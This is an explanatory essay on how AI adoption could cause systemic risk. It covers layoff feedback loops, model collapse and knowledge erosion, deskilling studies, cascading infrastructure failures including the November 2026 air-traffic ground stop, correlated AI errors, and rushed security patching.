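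Slow adoption of AI would help a society that uses the extra time to strengthen its institutions. Storm's *Russells Teapot* cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which about 80 per cent of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise expect organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities. But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume a sudden change, so a slow start does not refute their argument.

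### What the 2026 employment figures can show

All these arguments start from the claim that employers need fewer people, and the evidence for it is mixed. The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs that Irwin and Brown reported came from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which also found that white-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

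*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI, such as a generally weak job market, must therefore explain at least part of the Canadian fall.

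Together, the figures fit an early effect on beginners better than a general replacement of workers. They also suggest that many people are finding other work, though not always at the same pay, since initial earnings have fallen for the US graduates most exposed to AI. In the layoff trap's terms, some of the displaced income is being replaced, but perhaps not all of it.

The figures provide very little evidence about the later feedback loops, because employment and government responsiveness can change independently. To test the wider argument, researchers would have to track labour's share of output, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the share of major company decisions made by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues propose the first and third of these measures.

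The layoff trap predicts more specifically that profits should fall during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services, whereas ordinary cost-cutting should raise them. Bivens notes that the profit share in the United States declined as AI investment rose, but there were no layoffs on that scale, so the cost of the investment or something unrelated to AI could explain the decline. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves say that displacement has not yet reached the scale and speed at which the pattern would appear.

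## How reliance on AI could erode the knowledge AI depends on

The layoff trap works through wages and spending, but a second feedback loop could erode public knowledge even if everyone kept their job. A programmer with a puzzling error used to post a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the reply also helped others who later met the same error. Now the programmer can ask a chatbot, and the answer stays private. If people who rely on AI investigate less and publish less of what they find, developers will have to train later models on a smaller public record, or on one written by earlier models.

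There is some evidence for the first half of this loop. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites research showing that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), an appraisal of that paper, reports that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. It adds that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. An AI company that trains on its users' chats could then have more to learn from than before, even though less is available to the public.

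### Training models on their own output

The second half of the loop is easier to study, because researchers can run it on a computer. Suppose a word makes up 1 in 30,000 words of a text. A random sample of 30,000 words will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. If a developer trains the next model only on a sample that missed the word, the word is permanently lost, and the next sample will lose others.

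Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of degradation in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. Press coverage suggested that even small amounts of AI-written text would eventually ruin later models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. In one of Shumailov's results, a statistician estimates a normal distribution from a sample, draws a new sample from the estimate, and repeats. The error grows without limit, mainly because the estimated average drifts at random. After 100 rounds with samples of 100, the average is typically one standard deviation from the true value, and the spread has shrunk to about 60 per cent of its original size. In another result, a small language model's error levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model, which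 many people would not call a collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the most alarming studies delete all earlier data at every step, which developers have no reason to do. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) shows how much this deletion matters. Le trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each of twelve later generations on text that included the previous generation's output. Rare words here are those outside the 1,000 most common, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human writing.

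| Training text for each generation | Rare words left after 12 generations | Perplexity, as a multiple of the first model's |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 7.7 |
| 10% new human text | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% new human text | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% new human text | 86% | 1.3 |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 |

Even when only a tenth of the training text was new human writing, the decline stopped, though at a much lower level. Le also tested a larger language model, which at 125 million parameters is still tiny by current standards, and restarted it from its original pretrained weights each time. After ten generations of training only on its own output, it kept 59 per cent of its rare words. Its original training seems to have acted as a reserve of them.

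Theoretical work gives a similar picture. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks, but it also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse quickly anyway. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that for normal distributions any fixed share of real data is enough, and so is a share that shrinks slowly. However, the estimates approach the truth more slowly when that share is small, so a long-run guarantee may be of little use to a developer training the next few models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when developers use synthetic data alone. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the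 proportion of real data retained and the growth of the training set.

Developers usually filter synthetic text before training on it, which can help or hurt. When Le kept the half of the larger model's output that the model itself rated most likely, only 5 per cent of rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. The filter favoured typical text, so it tended to discard rare knowledge. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also finds that organisations lose diversity faster if they each select synthetic data by comparing it with their own narrow samples. A filter that checks claims against the world should do better because it brings in new information, for example by testing whether code runs.

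### Who will write the fresh text?

Human text can also go out of date. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them between model generations. When 30 per cent of the text was fresh and 40 per cent of people moved each time, the restarted models named a former city for 8 per cent of people, compared with 21 per cent for models that continued from their predecessor's weights. When nobody moved, the continued models were far more accurate than the restarted ones, because they kept what earlier generations had learned. Storing old data protects against forgetting, but somebody still has to find out what has changed.

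Le models how people choose between finding out facts themselves and asking AI. Suppose finding out a fact uses up 30 per cent of the value of a correct answer, while asking AI uses up none. People who find out for themselves are always right and keep 70 per cent of the value. As long as the AI is right more than 70 per cent of the time, people do better on average by asking it, so more of them ask. They then write down what the AI told them, later models copy it, and accuracy falls until it reaches 70 per cent. People are then no better off than they were before AI existed. Anthropologists call this Rogers' paradox, after a 1988 model of people who copy each other.

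If a share u of facts changes between one AI model and the next and finding out costs c, the share of training text that must come from people who found out for themselves is

f = u(1 − c)/(c(1 − u)),

assuming the AI copies its training text faithfully. With u at 5 per cent and c at 30 per cent, f is about 12 per cent. If AI also writes 30 per cent of the text directly, about 18 per cent of people must keep finding things out. If it writes 60 per cent, 31 per cent must.

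The paradox depends on everyone facing the same cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 60 per cent, and AI writes 30 per cent of the text, accuracy settles at 81 per cent and the average person keeps 84 per cent of the value of a correct answer, up from 70. Accuracy settles higher, at about 93 per cent, if people can check an AI's answer for 5 per cent of its value and look further only when it is wrong. Le has not tested these results on real users. The results also assume that developers train on whatever people write, although developers could also pay experts or collect measurements.

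### When learning itself becomes less worthwhile

In Le's model, the decline stops because people can always go back to finding things out themselves with the same effort as before. Acemoglu and colleagues consider what happens if learning becomes less rewarding as shared knowledge shrinks.

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know about the disease. Learning about the patient is the doctor's reward, while the added general knowledge mostly benefits others. If an AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has much less reason to work through the case, so the contribution to general knowledge is lost. In the model, advice about a particular case is useless to someone without the general knowledge to apply it. As general knowledge declines, doctors therefore have even less reason to make the effort, which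 makes general knowledge decline further.

If X is the stock of general knowledge and E is the total effort people put into learning, then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + kE) + Σ²,

where k is how much effort adds to the stock and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When X is small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to X². The effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent.

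If general knowledge halves when it is already scarce, keeping it at the new level takes a quarter of the effort it took before. How far people cut their effort depends on ε, which measures how strongly effort responds to the reward. If ε is 2, they cut it to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If ε is 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks further. The dividing line is at ε = 4, where a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34 per cent.

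Above that line, a society can settle either at a high level of knowledge or at none, and the more accurate AI advice is, the more knowledge the society must start with to reach the high level. Beyond a certain accuracy, it can only end up with none. Below the line, a society doesn't get stuck with no knowledge, but its knowledge still declines smoothly as AI advice improves, and approaches zero if accuracy increases without limit. In both cases, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in the long run than extremely accurate AI.

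Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which all this depends. They expect it to vary, since licensing, liability and pride in their work keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine has a good answer. They suggest comparing teams that receive AI tools at different times, but warn that this would capture only a short-term response. The threshold of 4 also applies to people's behaviour when general knowledge has almost gone, so a measurement taken today would show which side of the threshold a society is on only if the elasticity stays the same as knowledge declines, as the model's cost formula assumes.

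They also object that AI itself produces general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where AI discoveries arrive at a steady rate. The bad outcome is then a low level of knowledge instead of none. But the extension treats discovery as separate from the accuracy of AI's advice. If better AI brings both more discoveries and more accurate advice, knowledge could grow even while people study less, and the equations alone don't determine which effect is larger.

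Kallel and El Louadi describe AI advice getting worse as the stock of shared knowledge shrinks, and call this the theory's most distinctive prediction. The prediction comes from their own version of the argument. In the original equations, by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy is fixed, and advice loses its value only because people can no longer use it. Evidence that AI keeps improving would therefore count against the claim that shrinking knowledge degrades AI through its training data, but would not refute Acemoglu and colleagues.

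In another reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, which leaves out older people who teach younger ones. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a separate model to study AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds them back. They find that collective learning suffers if such a system updates too quickly, or if a single global system replaces several specialised ones.

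### A smooth decline and a real threshold

Two smaller models from 2026 both announce a tipping point, but only one of them has it. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, follow human ability H, the quality of data Q and the capability of AI models M. People hand over a share u of their thinking to AI. With the paper's own formulas for AI-written content filled in, the equations are

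dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM + r_M

The r terms stand for outside help such as education, and the other letters are positive constants. Wu and colleagues state that at a critical value of u the system goes through a transcritical bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and swap stability. But for any fixed u above 0 these equations are linear and have exactly one equilibrium, with

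H* = (a(1 − u) + r_H)/(bu).

A disturbance to the equilibrium dies away if three numbers, called eigenvalues, all have negative real parts. One is −bu. The other two are the roots of λ² + fβαuλ + edαu = 0, which also have negative real parts because every coefficient is positive. The equilibrium is therefore stable for every u above 0, and there is no other equilibrium with which it could exchange stability.

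Wu and colleagues place their threshold where Q changes most sharply as u, the reliance on AI, rises. In the exact solution, Q equals a constant plus another constant divided by u, so it falls most steeply at the smallest u on the graph. Starting the graph at a different u would therefore move the threshold. Heavy reliance on AI still does harm in this model, but a society that reduced its reliance would recover along the same curve. The equations could have a threshold if u depended on H, so that people relied on AI more as their own ability fell. Wu and colleagues present the work as a conceptual framework, not a validated model.

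Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, does derive a threshold. The stock z, between 0 and 1, is people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems. They maintain it by exploring, which means diagnosing, experimenting and revising for themselves:

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z,

where s is the amount of exploration, η is how fast exploring builds capacity, and ρ is how fast capacity decays without it. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which gives increasing returns. With γ = 2, if a low stock halves, an hour of exploring rebuilds only about a quarter as much as before, because there are fewer mentors and less experience to build on. Decay only halves, so it can overtake rebuilding.

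Battu's numerical example uses η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2 and s = 0.85 − 0.6 × AI use. The table compares it with human ability in Wu and colleagues' model, with a = b = 1 and no outside help. Only the shapes of the two results are comparable, not their scales.

| AI use | Human ability (Wu and colleagues) | High state of capacity (Battu) | Boundary (Battu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
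| 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | none | none |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | none | none |

Exploration falls below 0.5 when AI use reaches about 0.583. The high state and the boundary then meet and disappear, as they do in the overgrazed pasture, and capacity declines toward zero.

This decline takes time, and people can reverse it for much of that time. With no AI use, the boundary is only 0.046, so giving up AI restores capacity unless more than 95 per cent of it has been lost. Suppose capacity would fall by 63 per cent in five years without any exploration. If AI use jumps from 0 to its maximum, a society has about 25 years in which giving up AI would still restore capacity, or about 11 if it is only willing to cut AI use to 0.5.

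The threshold exists because Battu assumes γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, a small remaining stock rebuilds relatively quickly and recovery is smooth. The paper's numbers are illustrative. Battu also notes that AI can increase exploration, for instance by suggesting rival explanations for the user to test, and more AI use then raises capacity.

### Skill after people lose access to AI

All these arguments assume that people who rely on AI learn less or lose ability. Experiments support this for short periods, with exceptions. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran randomised trials with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first trial, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant that had the answers. Everyone then did three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these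 and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The second trial, with 585 people after exclusions, screened participants with a test beforehand instead. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of problems and the control group 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of that difference may be due to other differences between the people in each group.

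Other studies have found similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but again participants had chosen whether to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several more studies. In a high-school mathematics experiment, unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice but lowered their later unaided scores, while a version designed to tutor them largely removed the harm. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library. However, Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people while they used it, with no later loss of skill.

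These experiments mostly involve people learning or practising for minutes or weeks. Evidence on established professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients.

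A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before and 27.2 per cent after. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the difference almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures. For all 13 together, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 18 per cent lower and 11 per cent higher than before. The odds in the Polish study fell by about 27 per cent, which is outside that range. The two studies counted different growths and neither had a control group that never used AI, but together they make a general loss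 of skill look doubtful.

### Whether ideas become more alike

Work across a society could also become less varied even as each person's improves. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people who used ChatGPT to write essays produced more similar texts and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impaired thinking.

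Science may show the same pattern on a larger scale. Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow the range of topics science covers. Battu notes that this does not show that scientists have become less able to explore. They may just be choosing the topics where AI helps most, and could choose others if the rewards changed.

Battu proposes an experiment to distinguish a change of habit from a loss of capacity. Researchers would bring several groups to the same level of AI use, some after long heavy use and others after little, and then give them all an unfamiliar problem. If only current AI use matters, the groups should do equally well. If the groups with a history of heavy use do worse and retraining closes the gap, they had lost a capacity that takes time to rebuild.

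## How failures spread through shared systems

A single fault can stop services across a country within hours. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in connected parts. It may spread because a part fails and its neighbours must take on its load, or because other systems depend on what the part supplied. Many systems can also fail at once without affecting each other, because they contain the same flaw or their operators make the same mistake.

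### Overloaded neighbours and failed suppliers

Suppose ten power lines share a city's supply equally, and each disconnects if it has to carry more than 100 units. If each line normally carries 80, the city can lose two of them, because the other eight then carry exactly 100 each. A third failure would push the remaining seven to about 114, and they would all disconnect. If each line normally carries 92, the lines don't have enough spare capacity to absorb even one failure, because the other nine would then have to carry about 102 each and would disconnect, leaving the city without power.

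An organisation's own spare capacity does not help when its only supplier fails. A hospital with empty beds and idle nurses still can't look up a patient's allergies if the company that hosts its records goes offline. A second hosting company helps only if it doesn't depend on the same systems as the first. If both rent servers from the same cloud provider, one fault there can take both the records and the backup offline. The hospital may not know about this shared dependence if its contracts don't name the cloud provider.

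Two systems can also depend on each other. Power stations need a communications network to control them, and the network needs electricity. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2003 blackout across much of Italy that stranded 30,000 passengers on trains and led to the cancellation of every flight in the country.

### Two networks that need each other

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues used that blackout as their example in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). They modelled two networks with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and communication hubs. Links join the nodes within each network at random, with an average of k links per node. Each power station is paired with one hub. A node works only if it is connected to the main cluster of its own network and its partner also works.

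Suppose a storm destroys some of the power stations. Other stations lose their connection to the main cluster of stations and stop working. Every hub that relies on a stopped station also stops, which cuts more hubs off from the main cluster of hubs. Those hubs stop too, and so do the power stations that rely on them. The damage keeps spreading between stations and hubs until a round causes no new failures or nothing is left.

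If p is the share of power stations that survive the storm and P is the share of nodes still working at the end, then in a single network

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

A node has to survive the storm and have at least one link to the main cluster, and e^(−kP) is the chance that it has none. With two networks, a node and its partner both need such a link, so

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The table shows the results for very large networks with an average of four links per node.

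| Power stations that survive the storm | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as p falls and vanishes when p reaches 1/k, which is 25 per cent here. For two networks, writing y for kP turns the second equation into kp = y/(1 − e^(−y))². The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.455, at y = 1.256, so the only solution below p = 2.46/k is P = 0. With four links per node, this threshold is about 61.4 per cent, and the share of working nodes drops there from 31 per cent to zero.

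Just below the threshold, the cascade can slow down before the whole system fails. If 60 per cent of the power stations survive the storm, the working share falls to 53 per cent after the first round, then 43, 39 and 36. The eighth round removes only 1.4 percentage points and leaves 30 per cent working, so an operator might think the worst is over. The losses then grow again, and the fifteenth round destroys everything that remains.

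The model leaves out most of what protects real networks. Its nodes have no batteries or second supplier. It pairs nodes at random, whereas real equipment often depends on something nearby. A node cut off from the main cluster fails at once, although a real district with its own generator might keep running. The model also has no repairs, whereas in Italy electricity gradually returned to most places after several hours. Roni Parshani and colleagues showed, also in 2010, that the sudden drop becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network.

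A more realistic model can reverse the conclusion that coupling makes networks more vulnerable. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali and colleagues simulated how electricity flows through a grid, with a communications network helping to control the grid during a cascade. Closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. Mutual dependence can create a threshold that neither network has alone, but you can't tell whether it has by counting the links between them.

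### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied why accidents in complicated plants so often baffle their operators. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another reading suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted.

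Perrow blamed a combination of complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in room bookings can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults can combine before anybody understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because he thought they were inherent in such systems, even if they were rare.

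Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each device can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, because complex interactions call for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for instructions that everyone follows at once.

Perrow's categories are hard to measure, and people can easily label a system complex only after it has behaved unexpectedly. The good record of air traffic control is also evidence against the idea that tightly coupled systems must fail. But in November 2026, American air traffic control had a failure that closely fits his description.

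### The air-traffic failure of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar and communications signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights over the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for longer than at any time since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the agency's fullest account so far on 1 December, as reported in Great Bend Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026). The contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fibre. On 21 October, technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, tried and failed to install a router that lets old and new equipment communicate. A technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault. The router did not configure itself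 properly, but he forced the installation through. The router then sent a flood of messages down the backup copper line and into the wider network.

The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). That rate, only 200 to 250 a second, overwhelmed the FAA's ageing equipment. Repeated attempts can form a reinforcing loop, in which overloaded equipment fails to answer, the senders try again, and the load rises further. In this case the network settled once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas.

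The fault in the fibre line was hidden, and the backup line spread the problem. Bedford said the incident had exposed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. He also said the network breaks somewhere every day, but duplicate equipment often keeps these faults from disrupting flights. Technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble. That record was less reassuring than it may have seemed, because 68 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.

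Others dispute parts of this account. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford himself called a "bad installation" the preliminary root cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris for the router's configuration and for inadequate monitoring, but accepted that the FAA should have supervised the company better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) adds that his department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist quoted by Great Bend Post, suspects the accounts differ because everyone expects lawsuits.

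If Duffy is right about the monitoring, better monitoring could have shortened the accident, so it was less inevitable than Perrow's theory suggests. The accident also had a partial precedent in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights.

None of these explanations involves AI. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presents that week's failures as the first wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI, but it lists this failure under routine upgrades to old equipment.

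### Separate AI systems with the same weakness

Buying similar technology can cause organisations to fail together. *AI Resilience* (University of St.Gallen, 2026), which presents a report written with Zurich Insurance Group, warns that AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across entire industries.

Suppose two banks buy fraud detectors from rival companies. If both companies adapted the same AI model, a faulty update to it could make both banks block genuine payments. If the companies used different models trained on much the same data, both models may have learned the same mistake. If both detectors run in the same data centre, one power failure stops both. A bank that switches to a different model still depends on the same data centre, so it has to check separately for shared models, training data and data centres.

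Sharing an AI system can make banks fail together without making any single bank more likely to fail. Suppose each of 100 banks uses an AI system that fails one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, at least one bank fails on about one day in ten, and its customers can usually pay some other way. If all the banks use the same system, all 100 fail at once on one day in a thousand. Each bank faces the same risk in both cases, so it has little reason to pay extra for a different system.

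Shared mistakes also make extra checks less useful. Three AI reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But if half the faults each reviewer misses are also missed by the other two, they would together miss about 5 per cent, and a fourth reviewer of the same kind would barely help.

Some evidence suggests that AI models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Independent guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of the overlap may come from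 the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people too. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and they can't measure how often AI systems in use would break down on the same day.

### A flood of security fixes

AI can also push many organisations toward the same mistake even when it works as intended. Models now find software security flaws very quickly, and attackers have similar tools, so organisations are under pressure to install a fix, or patch, as soon as they learn of a flaw. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Organisations often install emergency patches in core systems within hours, without full testing. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Bank of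 America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

More fixes bring more breakdowns even if each fix is as safe as before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has one chance in a thousand of breaking something important. Installing 170 fixes then carries a 16 per cent chance of at least one breakdown, and installing 1,400 carries a 75 per cent chance. If rushed testing doubles the risk of each fix, the chance with 1,400 fixes rises to 94 per cent. Monthly releases also encourage organisations to make the same changes within the same few days.

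In the week around the air-traffic failure, a Microsoft 365 outage disrupted email for millions of people. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages, as did Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay. A classified network at the National Security Agency also went down. Most of the affected organisations blamed failed upgrades, and none reported an attack.

*The Washington Sun*, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused the outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches had contributed to the NSA and bank outages. However, Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rates the newspaper's claim as misleading, because official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA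 contradict it. Rushed fixes plainly do not explain the air-traffic failure. They are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the bank and NSA outages, and many of the outside experts who support it work for companies that sell security products.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that officials saw no link between the air-traffic failure and the Microsoft outage. These statements are compatible with the patching explanation. If two banks each install a hurried fix and break their own systems, neither has affected the other and no attacker has coordinated them, but the same pressure to patch quickly contributed to both failures. Investigators could test that explanation by comparing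 how often patches caused outages before and after the surge. The detailed findings that followed in early December concerned only air traffic.

Organisations may not need to rush every patch. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. Concentrating on the most dangerous flaws would leave more time to test the other fixes. But the count shows which flaws those were only in hindsight, and attackers with AI may soon be able to exploit many more.

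The rush may also be temporary. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems. Old software contains many undiscovered flaws, and AI is finding them much faster than before. The total number of flaws will fall only if organisations remove them faster than new code, much of which AI now writes, adds them.

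### Why service came back

On 13 November the FAA limited the danger by keeping aircraft on the ground while controllers could not rely on their radar and communications. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt as a precaution. It worked much like the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges. L3Harris blocked the two sites where the flood began, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., less than five hours after the trouble started. The FAA later switched off the function involved on more than 60 similar routers and stopped installing new ones.

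The network was working again the same evening, but airlines took days to clear the backlog because their aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Cartwright (2026) reports in *FAA Ground Stop* that more than 1,400 flights to, from or within the United States were cancelled that Sunday. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations in total but said the stop had not directly caused all of them.

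This serious disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, but it was not a collapse, because the airlines and the FAA kept their staff, equipment and authority throughout. The same is true of the banks and the NSA. If Clayton is right that the outages were unrelated, each one also mainly affected the organisation where it began and that organisation's customers.

The repairs were also possible because the repairers did not need the failed network to do their work. Technicians looking for the source of the flood still had electricity and telephones. Crews trying to restart a power grid after their phone network's batteries had run out would be much closer to the situation in Buldyrev's model, where each network needs the other to work.

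## What historical collapses show

The outages of November 2026 lasted hours or days. Archaeologists and historians study losses that took decades or centuries, and these are the only cases in which researchers can follow a collapse from beginning to end. But almost any explanation looks convincing to someone who already knows the ending. Rome survived invasions, plagues and civil wars for centuries before its western empire fell, so a good theory has to explain why such problems eventually became too much for it.

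### Rome and the cost of solving problems

Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, train specialists and add rules. The first solutions tend to take few resources and bring large benefits. Later ones take more and achieve less, and the society still has to maintain the old ones. Eventually maintenance takes so much that little is left for a new emergency. Roman gives a modern example of diminishing returns. In 1958, the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers and three times as much investment as in 1946 to produce the same number of patent applications.

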